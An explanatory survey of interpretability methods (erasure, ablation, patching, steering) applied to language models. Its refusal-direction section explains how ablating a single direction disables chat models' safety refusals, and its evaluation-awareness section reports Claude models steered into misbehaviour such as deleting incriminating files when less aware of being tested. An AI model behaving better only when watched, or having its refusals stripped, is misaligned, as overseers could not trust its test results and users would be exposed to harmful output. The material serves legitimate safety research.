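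They tested six properties: coarse parts of speech (12 classes), fine parts of speech (45 classes), dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject), named-entity types (such as person or place), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. They ran INLP until a linear classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

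A drop in word-prediction accuracy after the erasure could have other causes, so they added two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage, the drop is no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second restores the label by attaching a short vector that identifies it to each erased state, then retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, the erasure also removed other useful information.

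Without any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The score is this high because BERT could see the word in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
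| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it cost 32 points, while removing as many random directions cost fewer than 5, and restoring the label brought accuracy above its original level. (Attaching the labels to intact states and retraining also adds 3 to 4 points, so 97% is about as high as this control can go.)

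A probe found phrase starts with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet when Elazar and colleagues erased the information about phrase boundaries, word prediction improved slightly. The final layer evidently contains this information, but word prediction does not depend on it.

The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so a control that removes 738 random directions leaves only 30. This control reduced accuracy to 12%, nearly as low as the erasure did. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 74%, so the erasure had also removed much other information.

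Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure (absolute rank correlation below 0.1, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated in general, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The size of the damage also depends on how many directions INLP removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, so they decline to rank the properties by importance. The phrase boundaries better support their argument that probe scores do not show what a model uses, because a probe could find the boundaries but the model did not need them for its predictions.

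They then repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, so that the model had to infer it from the context. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy from 57% to 33%, while the random control reduced it to 55%. The damage was very uneven. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT began putting content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" in place of "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or a verb for 200 before the erasure and 3,982 after it. General damage to the hidden state is unlikely to produce this confusion, so the pattern of errors supports the claim about part of speech better than the average drop in accuracy does.

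The damage from erasing a property depended on the layer. With the target word hidden, erasing part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. Erasing phrase starts did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small. Finding no effect at the final layer therefore doesn't rule out that the model used the property earlier.

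### Repeating the test with more precise erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test for the three properties whose data they could obtain. Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class, which meant 12 for coarse part of speech, while INLP removed 240. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets.

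| Eraser | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, the random control did more damage than the erasure for two of the three properties, so those results would not support any claim about whether the model uses those properties. One of the two was fine part of speech, which had passed the control in the original study. With the other two erasers, all three properties passed, because removing a few dozen random directions did almost no harm. Restoring the labels then brought accuracy to about 97% for every property.

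Part of INLP's failure comes from how the control counts directions. Each round of INLP adds one direction per class, and many of these directions overlap. In the runs with hidden target words, INLP removed a nominal 738 directions for dependency labels, but the number of independent dimensions in the data fell by only 425. Random directions almost never overlap, so removing 738 of them removes 738 dimensions. In the runs shown in the table, the control for dependency labels used 779 random directions, more than the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and so erased the hidden state entirely. A fairer control would remove as many dimensions as INLP does.

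The rerun supports the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but it greatly reduces the estimate of how much BERT relies on them. The loss from erasing dependency labels shrinks from 85 points with INLP to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Erasing fine part of speech, rather than the dependency label, now causes the largest loss. Mean projection and LEACE give the same theoretical guarantee, yet their losses differ by 3 to 7 points, so the size of a loss depends partly on the eraser. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment and did not retest named entities or phrase boundaries.

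### The refusal direction

Erasing a property from BERT usually took dozens or hundreds of directions, but ablating a single direction can largely stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of the 13 open chat models they studied, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

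They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and computed the mean difference at every layer, for each of the template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. This gave many candidate directions. On separate validation instructions, they chose the candidate whose ablation reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions:

- adding the direction to harmless instructions had to make the model refuse them;
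- ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged;
- it had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since a direction near the output might only block the word "I", with which many refusals begin.

They then ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 new harmful instructions. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct, the share of refusals fell from 95% to 1%. The share of answers that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%, so in most cases the model was producing harmful content and not merely avoiding stock phrases.

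The ablation left other abilities mostly intact. The same model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.8 to 65.0. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where all 13 models lost 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes come close to topics that models refuse to discuss. This selectivity is strong evidence for necessity, because an ablation that simply broke the model would have damaged other abilities too.

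They also tested the reverse by adding the mean difference at the layer it came from, which made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. The direction is therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal, in the sense defined earlier, on the instructions they tested.

Separation alone would not have led to this result. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by what happened when they intervened, and not by how well each one classified. They also checked the direction in four base models, the versions that exist before chat training. It distinguished harmful from harmless instructions about as clearly there as in the chat models. They infer that chat training did not create the direction but connected an existing one to refusal. If so, a probe would score similarly before and after the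 change that made the signal matter. (Later work cited by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found that base models already refuse fairly often, so the connection may partly predate chat training.)

### What later work changed about the refusal result

Arditi and colleagues did not claim to know whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". Their method cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that models refuse. *Minionese* (2026) describes a later study that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. In that study, a model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) had suppressed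 the refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute that there is only one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal, instead of computing them from averages. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model they tested, and ablating mixtures of these also reduced refusal. Perpendicular directions need not be independent, since ablating one weakened another in later layers. The researchers therefore looked for directions that barely affected one another when ablated. They found several, and each reduced refusal more than random vectors did. Ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one.

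This is consistent with the original ablation result. If a model refuses only when several contributions add up to more than some threshold, removing any large one can be enough to stop the refusal. But the finding means we can't conclude that this direction is the whole mechanism just because refusal fails without it.

Joad and colleagues found another limit to the result. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that treat the model as human. Most pairs of directions were only moderately similar, with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction). They then ablated each direction in three models and measured the share of previously refused prompts, drawn from a common pool, that the model now answered. The share was below a quarter in 27 of the 33 combinations of direction and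 model. When they ablated a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, the share was 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2.

The mixed direction's success suggests that the different refusals share a component, which directions computed from one kind of prompt capture poorly. Sampling noise may add to the problem, since Joad and colleagues estimated each single-category direction from 32 prompts per class, a quarter of the number that Arditi and colleagues used. Depending on the direction, ablation removed between almost none and 74% of refusals, but all 11 directions had nearly the same effect when added. At the strengths Joad and colleagues report, adding any one of them made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones.

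## Replacing or pushing the signal and watching the output

If a network uses a signal to represent a concept, changing the signal's value should make the network behave as though the concept had changed. Ablation tests a less specific prediction, that something gets worse when the signal is removed. Suppose a language model is about to continue "The author near the window" with "is", and changing its hidden state along one direction makes it write "are" instead. General damage could have produced any of thousands of words, so it is an unlikely explanation for a switch to the verb form that fits a plural subject.

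Patching and steering both test this prediction.

### Patching one sentence pair, step by step

Take "The author near the window" as the *base* sentence and "The authors near the window" as the *source*. They differ only in the number of the subject, and we assume that they have equally many tokens, so that their positions line up. The log odds of "are" over "is" measure which verb the model prefers:

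z = log (p(are) / p(is)).

The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

1. **Base run.** The model reads the base sentence and gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.02, so z = −3.0.
2. **Source run.** It reads the source sentence and gives "is" 0.03 and "are" 0.30, so z = 2.3. We store its hidden states.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the base sentence again, but at one layer we replace the hidden state over "author" with the stored state over "authors". The later layers compute as usual. The model now gives "is" 0.10 and "are" 0.20, so z = 0.7.
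4. **Comparison.** Replacing the whole sentence raised z by 5.3, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the total effect. The patch raised it by 3.7, or 70% of the total effect.

The subject's number therefore influences the verb mostly through this one hidden state. The same steps work for facts. In an example by Makelov and colleagues, the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the base is "The Colosseum is in". If patching a component makes the model continue the base with "Paris", that component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

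Repeating the patch at every layer shows where information about the noun's grammatical number travels. Before the first layer, the two sentences differ only in the noun's vector, so patching it has the same effect as replacing the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model predicts the verb from the final token's state alone, so patching the noun has no effect. At some layers in between, attention must carry the noun's number to the final token, and the effect of patching the noun shrinks as this happens.

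Patching every position of one layer always gives exactly the total effect, because the later layers receive nothing else that differs between the two sentences. Patching a single position can give a smaller effect, as Tanyel and Ayvaz show with movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In a small Qwen model, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

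The result from a single pair can be misleading, so researchers average over many pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz also run each pair in both directions, from singular to plural and from plural to singular. An intervention that only made "are" more likely would push the output toward the expected verb in one direction and away from it by the same amount in the other, so its average effect would be zero.

### Patching a direction

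A patch of the whole hidden state shows where the information is, but not which part of the state carries it. To test a single direction, given by a unit vector v, we replace only the projection onto v:

h' = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v.

The patch leaves everything orthogonal to v at its value from the base run. Makelov and colleagues point out that such a patch works only if the projection onto v differs between the two inputs, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and if the output can respond to that change. A good probe direction meets the first condition but may fail the second.

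In the three-number model, the output is h2 + h3. Suppose the base is an average false statement, with the state (−3, −1, 0), and the source is an average true one, with the state (3, 1, 0). Patching h1 gives (3, −1, 0), and the output stays at −1. Patching h2 gives (−3, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1. Patching h3 replaces a 0 with a 0, so the output doesn't change. The test correctly picks out h2 as the signal the model uses.

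Researchers often score patches by *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs for which the patched run gives the correct answer for the concept's new value. In the three-number model, with pairs of opposite labels, patching h2 scores 84%, because the patched output equals the source's output and the model is right 84% of the time. Patching h1 or h3 doesn't change the model's answer to the base statement. That answer matches the source's label only when the model was wrong about the base, so these patches score 16%.

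IIA measures only which answer is more likely after the patch, while log odds also show the size of the effect. In the sentence about the author, IIA would count a patch that brought z to −0.1 as a failure and one that brought it to 0.1 as a success, although the two effects are almost equal.

A high IIA also doesn't mean that the model uses every part of the direction. Patching the three-number model along its mean difference, (0.95, 0.32, 0), gives an IIA of 82%, nearly as high as patching h2 alone, even though the direction is mostly h1.

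### Learning which direction to patch

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for the direction by running the intervention itself. The researcher first writes down a small causal model of the task, for instance that the number of the subject determines the verb. This gives an expected answer for each pair, namely the verb that should follow if the number came from the source sentence. DAS then repeats three operations:

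1. Patch the base run along the current directions. If these are the columns of a matrix P, all perpendicular and of length 1, the patched state is h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).
2. Compute a loss that is large when the patched model gives the expected verb a low probability, usually the cross-entropy −log p(expected verb).
3. Adjust P by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

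Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new input pairs measures how well the result generalises. Unlike a probe's loss, the loss in distributed alignment search (DAS) depends on what the network outputs after the patch. DAS can therefore find a direction that affects the answer even when no probe would have identified it.

Several benchmarks compare methods for choosing what to patch. The methods on CausalGym, which include DAS, linear probes, mean differences and principal components, all apply the same kind of patch and differ only in how they choose the directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe CausalGym's score as a measure of how strongly a patch shifts the log odds towards the source's answer. RAVEL and MIB use IIA, which measures how often the patched model gives the expected answer. One RAVEL task, for example, is to name the language spoken in a city. All three benchmarks include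 whole-state patching as a baseline. DAS does very well on CausalGym, but it often scores higher than copying the whole state, so it is unclear how much of its effect comes from the network itself.

### Steering and its safeguards

Patching needs a second input that supplies the new value. Steering needs only a direction w, which the experimenter adds to the hidden state while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker use the formula

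h' = h + a‖h‖w,

where w has length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and a is the strength. With a = 0.03, the added vector is 3% as long as the state itself. Scaling by ‖h‖ matters because models differ enormously in the size of their numbers. In the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A push of fixed length could overwhelm the first model and barely touch the second.

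Bajwa and Poesio scale their pushes differently, so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. They steer with coefficients from −2 to 2, so they can compare directions from different kinds of probe at the same multiple of the gap between the classes.

Plotting how often the behaviour occurs against the strength *a* gives a *dose-response curve*. If the signal promotes the behaviour, the behaviour should become more common as *a* rises above zero and less common as *a* falls below it. Damage would produce a different curve, because a large enough change to the hidden state in either direction makes a model worse at its task.

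For small a, pushing along almost any direction has an effect roughly proportional to a, so reversing the push reverses the effect. Testing both signs therefore does not show that the chosen direction is special. To test that, the experimenter has to compare it with pushes of the same length in random directions.

A direction can also appear effective because it disturbs the model more than others do. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure a side effect on neutral sentences, in their case from Wikipedia. For each sentence x in a set N, they compare the probabilities of the next token without steering, p₀, and with steering, p_a:

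K = (1/|N|) Σₓ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_a(·|x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions p and q is Σ p log(p/q), summed over all tokens. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they become more different. If a model gave two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changed these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.02. Sadeghi and Becker choose a small value of K, find the strength at which each direction reaches it, and compare the steering effects at those strengths. K is measured only on neutral text, so they note that two directions with the same K can still disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

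Another safeguard is to check that the model still writes coherent text. A strong push can make a model produce nonsense, which a crude measure of behaviour can misclassify. For example, a search for phrases like "I cannot" would count a garbled reply to a harmful request as compliance, because it contains no refusal. Experimenters can discard incoherent replies, but if these cluster on certain prompts, the remaining replies are no longer a fair sample. They can avoid this problem by keeping the push weak enough that few replies are incoherent.

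The result of a steering test can also depend on which outcome is measured. Bajwa and Poesio measure how steering changes the model's own verdict about a text, and they use a judge model to rate how strongly the steered model's writing shows the behaviour. They report that the two measures can contradict each other.

Even with these safeguards, steering can make it look as if the model uses a signal that it never uses. The following table compares patching and steering in the three-number model, where the output for an average false statement is −1 before either intervention.

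| Number | Output after patching from a true statement | IIA | Output after adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | −1 | 16% | −1 |
| h2 | 1 | 84% | 1 |
| h3 | −1 | 16% | 1 |

Both methods correctly show no effect for h1, the number with the best separation. The model uses only h2, but steering cannot distinguish it from h3. Adding any amount, positive or negative, to either one changes the output by that amount, so their dose-response curves are identical. A side-effect budget would not separate them either, because the two pushes change the output equally on every input.

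Recording h3 over many ordinary statements would expose the mistake, because h3 never changes. Before steering a signal in a real model, an experimenter can likewise check whether the signal varies with the behaviour.

### A model's confidence and its decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues combined recording and steering to test whether a language model uses its own confidence when it decides whether to answer a question. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, which they converted to multiple choice with four options.

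The models first answered every question without being able to abstain. The team measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match the model's actual accuracy on 1,000 other questions. The team then repeated the original questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

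GPT-4o now abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% on the full set. An increase of 0.1 in its first-phase confidence predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in the probability of abstaining. The team also tested how hard the question was, how easily a search could find relevant text, and the question's topic and wording as predictors. In a statistical model with all the predictors, confidence had an effect about ten times larger than any other.

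So far this is a correlation, like a probe's. For the causal test, the team steered Gemma 3 27B, since they had access to its hidden states. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it could abstain, and ranked them by

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining).

They picked 25 questions from the top of the ranking and 25 from the bottom. To get the vector, they took the average hidden state at the last token of the prompt for each group and subtracted the low group's from the high group's. They used only questions Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector would not encode whether Gemma was right. They also balanced how often Gemma had chosen options 1 to 4 in each group, so that the vector would not encode a particular option.

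They scaled the vector to 3% of the hidden state's length, multiplied it by a factor from 0.5 to 2, and added it to or subtracted it from one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions. The table shows the results for the largest factor, averaged over layers 30 to 40.

| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| None | 28.2% | – |
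| Towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Gemma abstained steadily less often as the steering strength rose from its lowest to its highest value (r = −0.99). It attempted questions it would otherwise have skipped and got more of them wrong, as one would expect if steering had raised its confidence. It still answered 54% correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so steering had not destroyed its ability to answer.

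Kumaran and colleagues also estimated how steering had its effect. They attribute 67% of it to a shift of probability between the real answers and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in the rule that maps confidence to abstention. The 67% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the shift is treated as an intermediate step but is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma abstains when the option to abstain has the highest probability, and the shift is the change in that option's probability relative to the best answer's. The shift would therefore account for much of the effect even if steering had acted on something other than confidence.

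The vector may also contain the decision itself as well as the confidence behind it, because it contrasts states in which Gemma leaned towards answering with states in which it leaned towards abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues chose this setting because they wanted to steer confidence in the form it takes when Gemma can abstain. A vector built from the runs without a fifth option would have been a stricter test of whether confidence alone drives the decision. They also compared the steered runs only with unsteered ones, not with runs steered in random directions, so the experiment does not show how much an arbitrary push of the same size would have changed the rate.

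In a final phase, they did not change the hidden states and told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase still predicted its choices, and a one-point increase in confidence offset an increase of about 1.8 points in the threshold. Both therefore mattered for the decision, as they would if the model compared its confidence with a cutoff. Gemma largely ignored the original instruction, so they tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

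The results are strong evidence that something closely tied to confidence drives abstention. Unlike h3, it varies on ordinary questions and predicts what the models do on them, and pushing it in Gemma has a large effect in the expected direction.

The study also found that a less accurate signal can influence behaviour. The models rated their confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the output probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models after the team accounted for the probabilities.

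An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker supports the same conclusion and adds the controls that the Gemma test lacked. They steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions under a fixed limit on side effects, and compared this with steering along a random direction under the same limit. They sorted wrong answers by how often the model repeated them when it answered the question five more times. Steering increased abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on errors that the model repeated at most twice, but by only 2 to 5 points on errors that it repeated at least four times. A push that only made the models say "I don't know" would have affected both groups more evenly. If a model abstains below some level of confidence, a moderate push should mainly change the answers it was already unsure of.

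### Steering against awareness of being tested

AI companies use steering to study a problem with their safety tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the testing report the company published with the model, describes an attempt to measure how much this matters.

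Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios where it could do something wrong and apparently escape notice, for example by deleting incriminating files while logging was off. In over 80% of the scenarios, the model wrote that it might be in a test. It did not misbehave in any of the 100.

The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against one direction at a time, at every token, and used a classifier to exclude garbled replies.

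| Test | Remarked on being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a chance to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the 100 scenarios, steering along any of the 14 directions reduced how often the model said it was being tested. Most of the directions left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Steering along ten random SAE features of the same length reduced these remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. One or two bad actions in 100 scenarios would be hard to distinguish from chance, but some directions caused eight or nine, while none of the random features caused any. The directions therefore have a more specific effect than disturbing the model in general.

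It is less clear what the directions represent. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction could combine awareness of testing with a disposition to behave ethically, although none of the labels or prompts mentions ethics. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual even when models misbehave without steering. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that did not noticeably degrade the text, and calls for more systematic methods.

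Steering a version of the model from partway through training against these directions raised misbehaviour more than steering the final version did. In some cases, the rate exceeded that of the preceding model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios without steering. The final version stayed below that rate even when steered. Anthropic infers that some of the improvement during training probably came from awareness of being tested, but that the model's behaviour had also improved independently of it.

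For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used controls closer to the directions under test. It derived three directions from pairs of otherwise similar prompts that differed in whether an agent recognises a test, whether someone is monitoring its outputs, or whether it behaves differently when observed. It built the control directions the same way from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These controls address a weakness of random features, which differ from the tested directions in how the researchers obtained them as well as in what they represent.

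The researchers steered at all layers with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of the hidden state in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept incoherent replies negligible. Steering an early version of the model against the three directions moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, mainly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. Steering had only small effects on deception, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 on that measure. The steered model still misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

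An effect of this kind doesn't settle how a model will behave in real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's two readings of a similar result for that model. The first is that the model would help with misuse more often when it doesn't suspect a test. The second is that wondering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and steering removes a useful safeguard. Under both readings the signal influences behaviour, so the steering result is consistent with either. Mowshowitz also reports that steering reduced what the model said about being tested more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness. If so, the experiment may underestimate the influence of the awareness that remained.

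In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, the company has found that this awareness has only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

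## Does a high separation score predict a causal effect?

In the three-number model, h1 separates the labels almost perfectly but does not affect the answer, so a high score does not guarantee a causal effect. An effect could still be more likely when the score is high. If most signals that separate the labels well in trained networks affected the output, and most that separate them poorly did not, researchers could use AUROC to choose which directions to test with an intervention.

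Researchers disagree about whether a high separation score predicts a causal effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* concludes that how easily a signal can be read and how much it influences the model are different quantities, so researchers need to measure both. Elazar and colleagues had made a similar argument after finding no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage caused by erasing the signal. Others attribute many failed interventions to weak probes. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Adil (2026) argue that a probe's quality predicts whether ablating its direction changes behaviour, provided that quality means more than beating chance.

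### Counting objects

The counting study fine-tuned a vision transformer to count the black shapes in an image, from 1 to 10. The model divides the image into square tiles and keeps a hidden state for each tile, plus one for an extra token called CLS. Through attention, a tile's state can also carry information from the rest of the image. A classifier predicts the count from the CLS token's final state. The model counted correctly on every test image.

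The researchers compared an image of two shapes with a copy that lacked one of them. They copied the shared shape's hidden state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. At the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The shared shape was the same in both images, so its state must have carried information about the other shape. At the final layers, the same patches had no effect.

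Linear probes gave nearly the opposite results. Their accuracy at decoding the count from the shapes' tiles was poor at the middle layers and over 90% at the final ones. They decoded the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only at the final layers.

Parts of this mismatch have ordinary explanations. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so the tiles cannot affect the answer after the last attention step, however accurately they encode the count. In the middle layers, the probe had a harder task than the patch, because it had to name one of ten counts while the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. In images with three or four shapes, patching a single shape into a one-shape run raised the answer to 2 but never to the full count. The middle-layer states may therefore hold rough information about the count,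 and a probe trained only to tell 1 from 2 might have done much better. The tiles were probably still adding the original count to the CLS token after the middle-layer patch. If so, the count in the CLS token contributes to the answer, but too little to change it alone.

The study covers 20 image pairs in one model. Still, a researcher who had only the probe results would have looked for the count in the tiles at the final layers, where changing it has no effect.

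### Matching brackets

Hierarchical structure allows a stricter test because researchers can compute every relevant variable exactly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets of 20 or more types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which programmers call the top of the stack. The models had two layers with one attention head each and closed at least 98% of distant pairs correctly.

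Three variables describe a position in such a sequence. They are depth (the number of brackets currently open), distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting), and the top of the stack. For depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states and then ablated the directions the probes used. For the top of the stack, they measured the second layer's attention to the correct opening bracket and then blocked that one connection.

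| Variable | How well it can be read | Intervention | Change in accuracy on distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | correlation of 0.67 with the true value | ablate the probe's directions | none |
| Distance | correlation of 0.35 | ablate two of the probe's directions | none |
| Top of the stack | about 98% of attention goes to the correct bracket | block attention to that bracket | −97 points |

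Blocking a randomly chosen connection reduced performance by only 1.4 points. Depth shows the clearest gap between prediction and causal effect. On harder versions of the task, the probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth, but ablating its directions still didn't hurt performance. Distance is a weaker case because, on the basic task, the distance probe did worse than always guessing the average.

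However, the table also compares different interventions. Blocking attention cuts off all the information the closing bracket could get from its partner, whereas an ablation removes only a few directions from a state. When Sharma and colleagues ablated a top-of-stack direction, it did much less damage than blocking attention, even though a probe could read the top of the stack from the hidden states with 100% accuracy. Some of the contrast between depth and the top of the stack therefore comes from the choice of intervention.

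Another of their experiments suggests that the ablated directions do contribute to the answer. An attention head computes its attention by comparing a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Removing eight probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys lowered the attention on the correct bracket by 0.78. The probes came from states after the final layer, where an ablation is too late to change the head's attention, which may be why ablating there had little effect. Sharma and colleagues report no random control for the query and key test, but it needs one because removing random directions can do a lot of damage. In the hidden states, ablating two random directions lowered performance by 20 points and ablating eight lowered it by 49, while ablating as many distance directions lowered it by 0 and 1.5.

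Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, had found a similar pattern in BERT with real sentences. They studied how the model matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. Probes could recover the subject's number from the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, but interventions showed that BERT used this information only at the subject and at words that agree with it. The probing metrics they tested did not distinguish these words from the rest.

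### Similar accuracy, different control

The dissociations so far come from comparing places within one network. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared four language models on the same questions in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They looked at facts such as "Paris is part of France" or "Babe Ruth was a baseball player" in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each category, such as "part of France", they derived a direction in the hidden states of its members.

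Their accuracy score is the share of entities whose hidden state projects most strongly onto the correct category's direction. To measure control, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the hidden state of "Paris", added the one for "part of Germany", and checked whether the model now preferred "Germany". The table gives averages over the five domains, calculated from their results, along with the results for organisms, where the models differ most.

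| Model | Accuracy, average | Control, average | Accuracy, organisms | Control, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

Qwen3 14B is much harder to control than Llama 3.1 8B, and the accuracy scores would not have predicted this difference. The successes do depend on the direction of the push, since pushes of the same length in random directions changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer as intended in only 0.14% of attempts.

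Some of the same results support the opposing view. In every model, accuracy was lowest for research topics, where control never exceeded 19%. Accuracy and control also rose together across methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple average of the members' states scored 40% on accuracy and 16% on control, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) scored 55% and 35%, and the method of Sakata and colleagues scored 75% and 56%. But their method, unlike an ordinary probe, computes how small changes in an entity's hidden state affect the model's later representation of the category, so its directions already reflect the model's computation. Sakata and colleagues also tuned its settings to maximise accuracy and control jointly.

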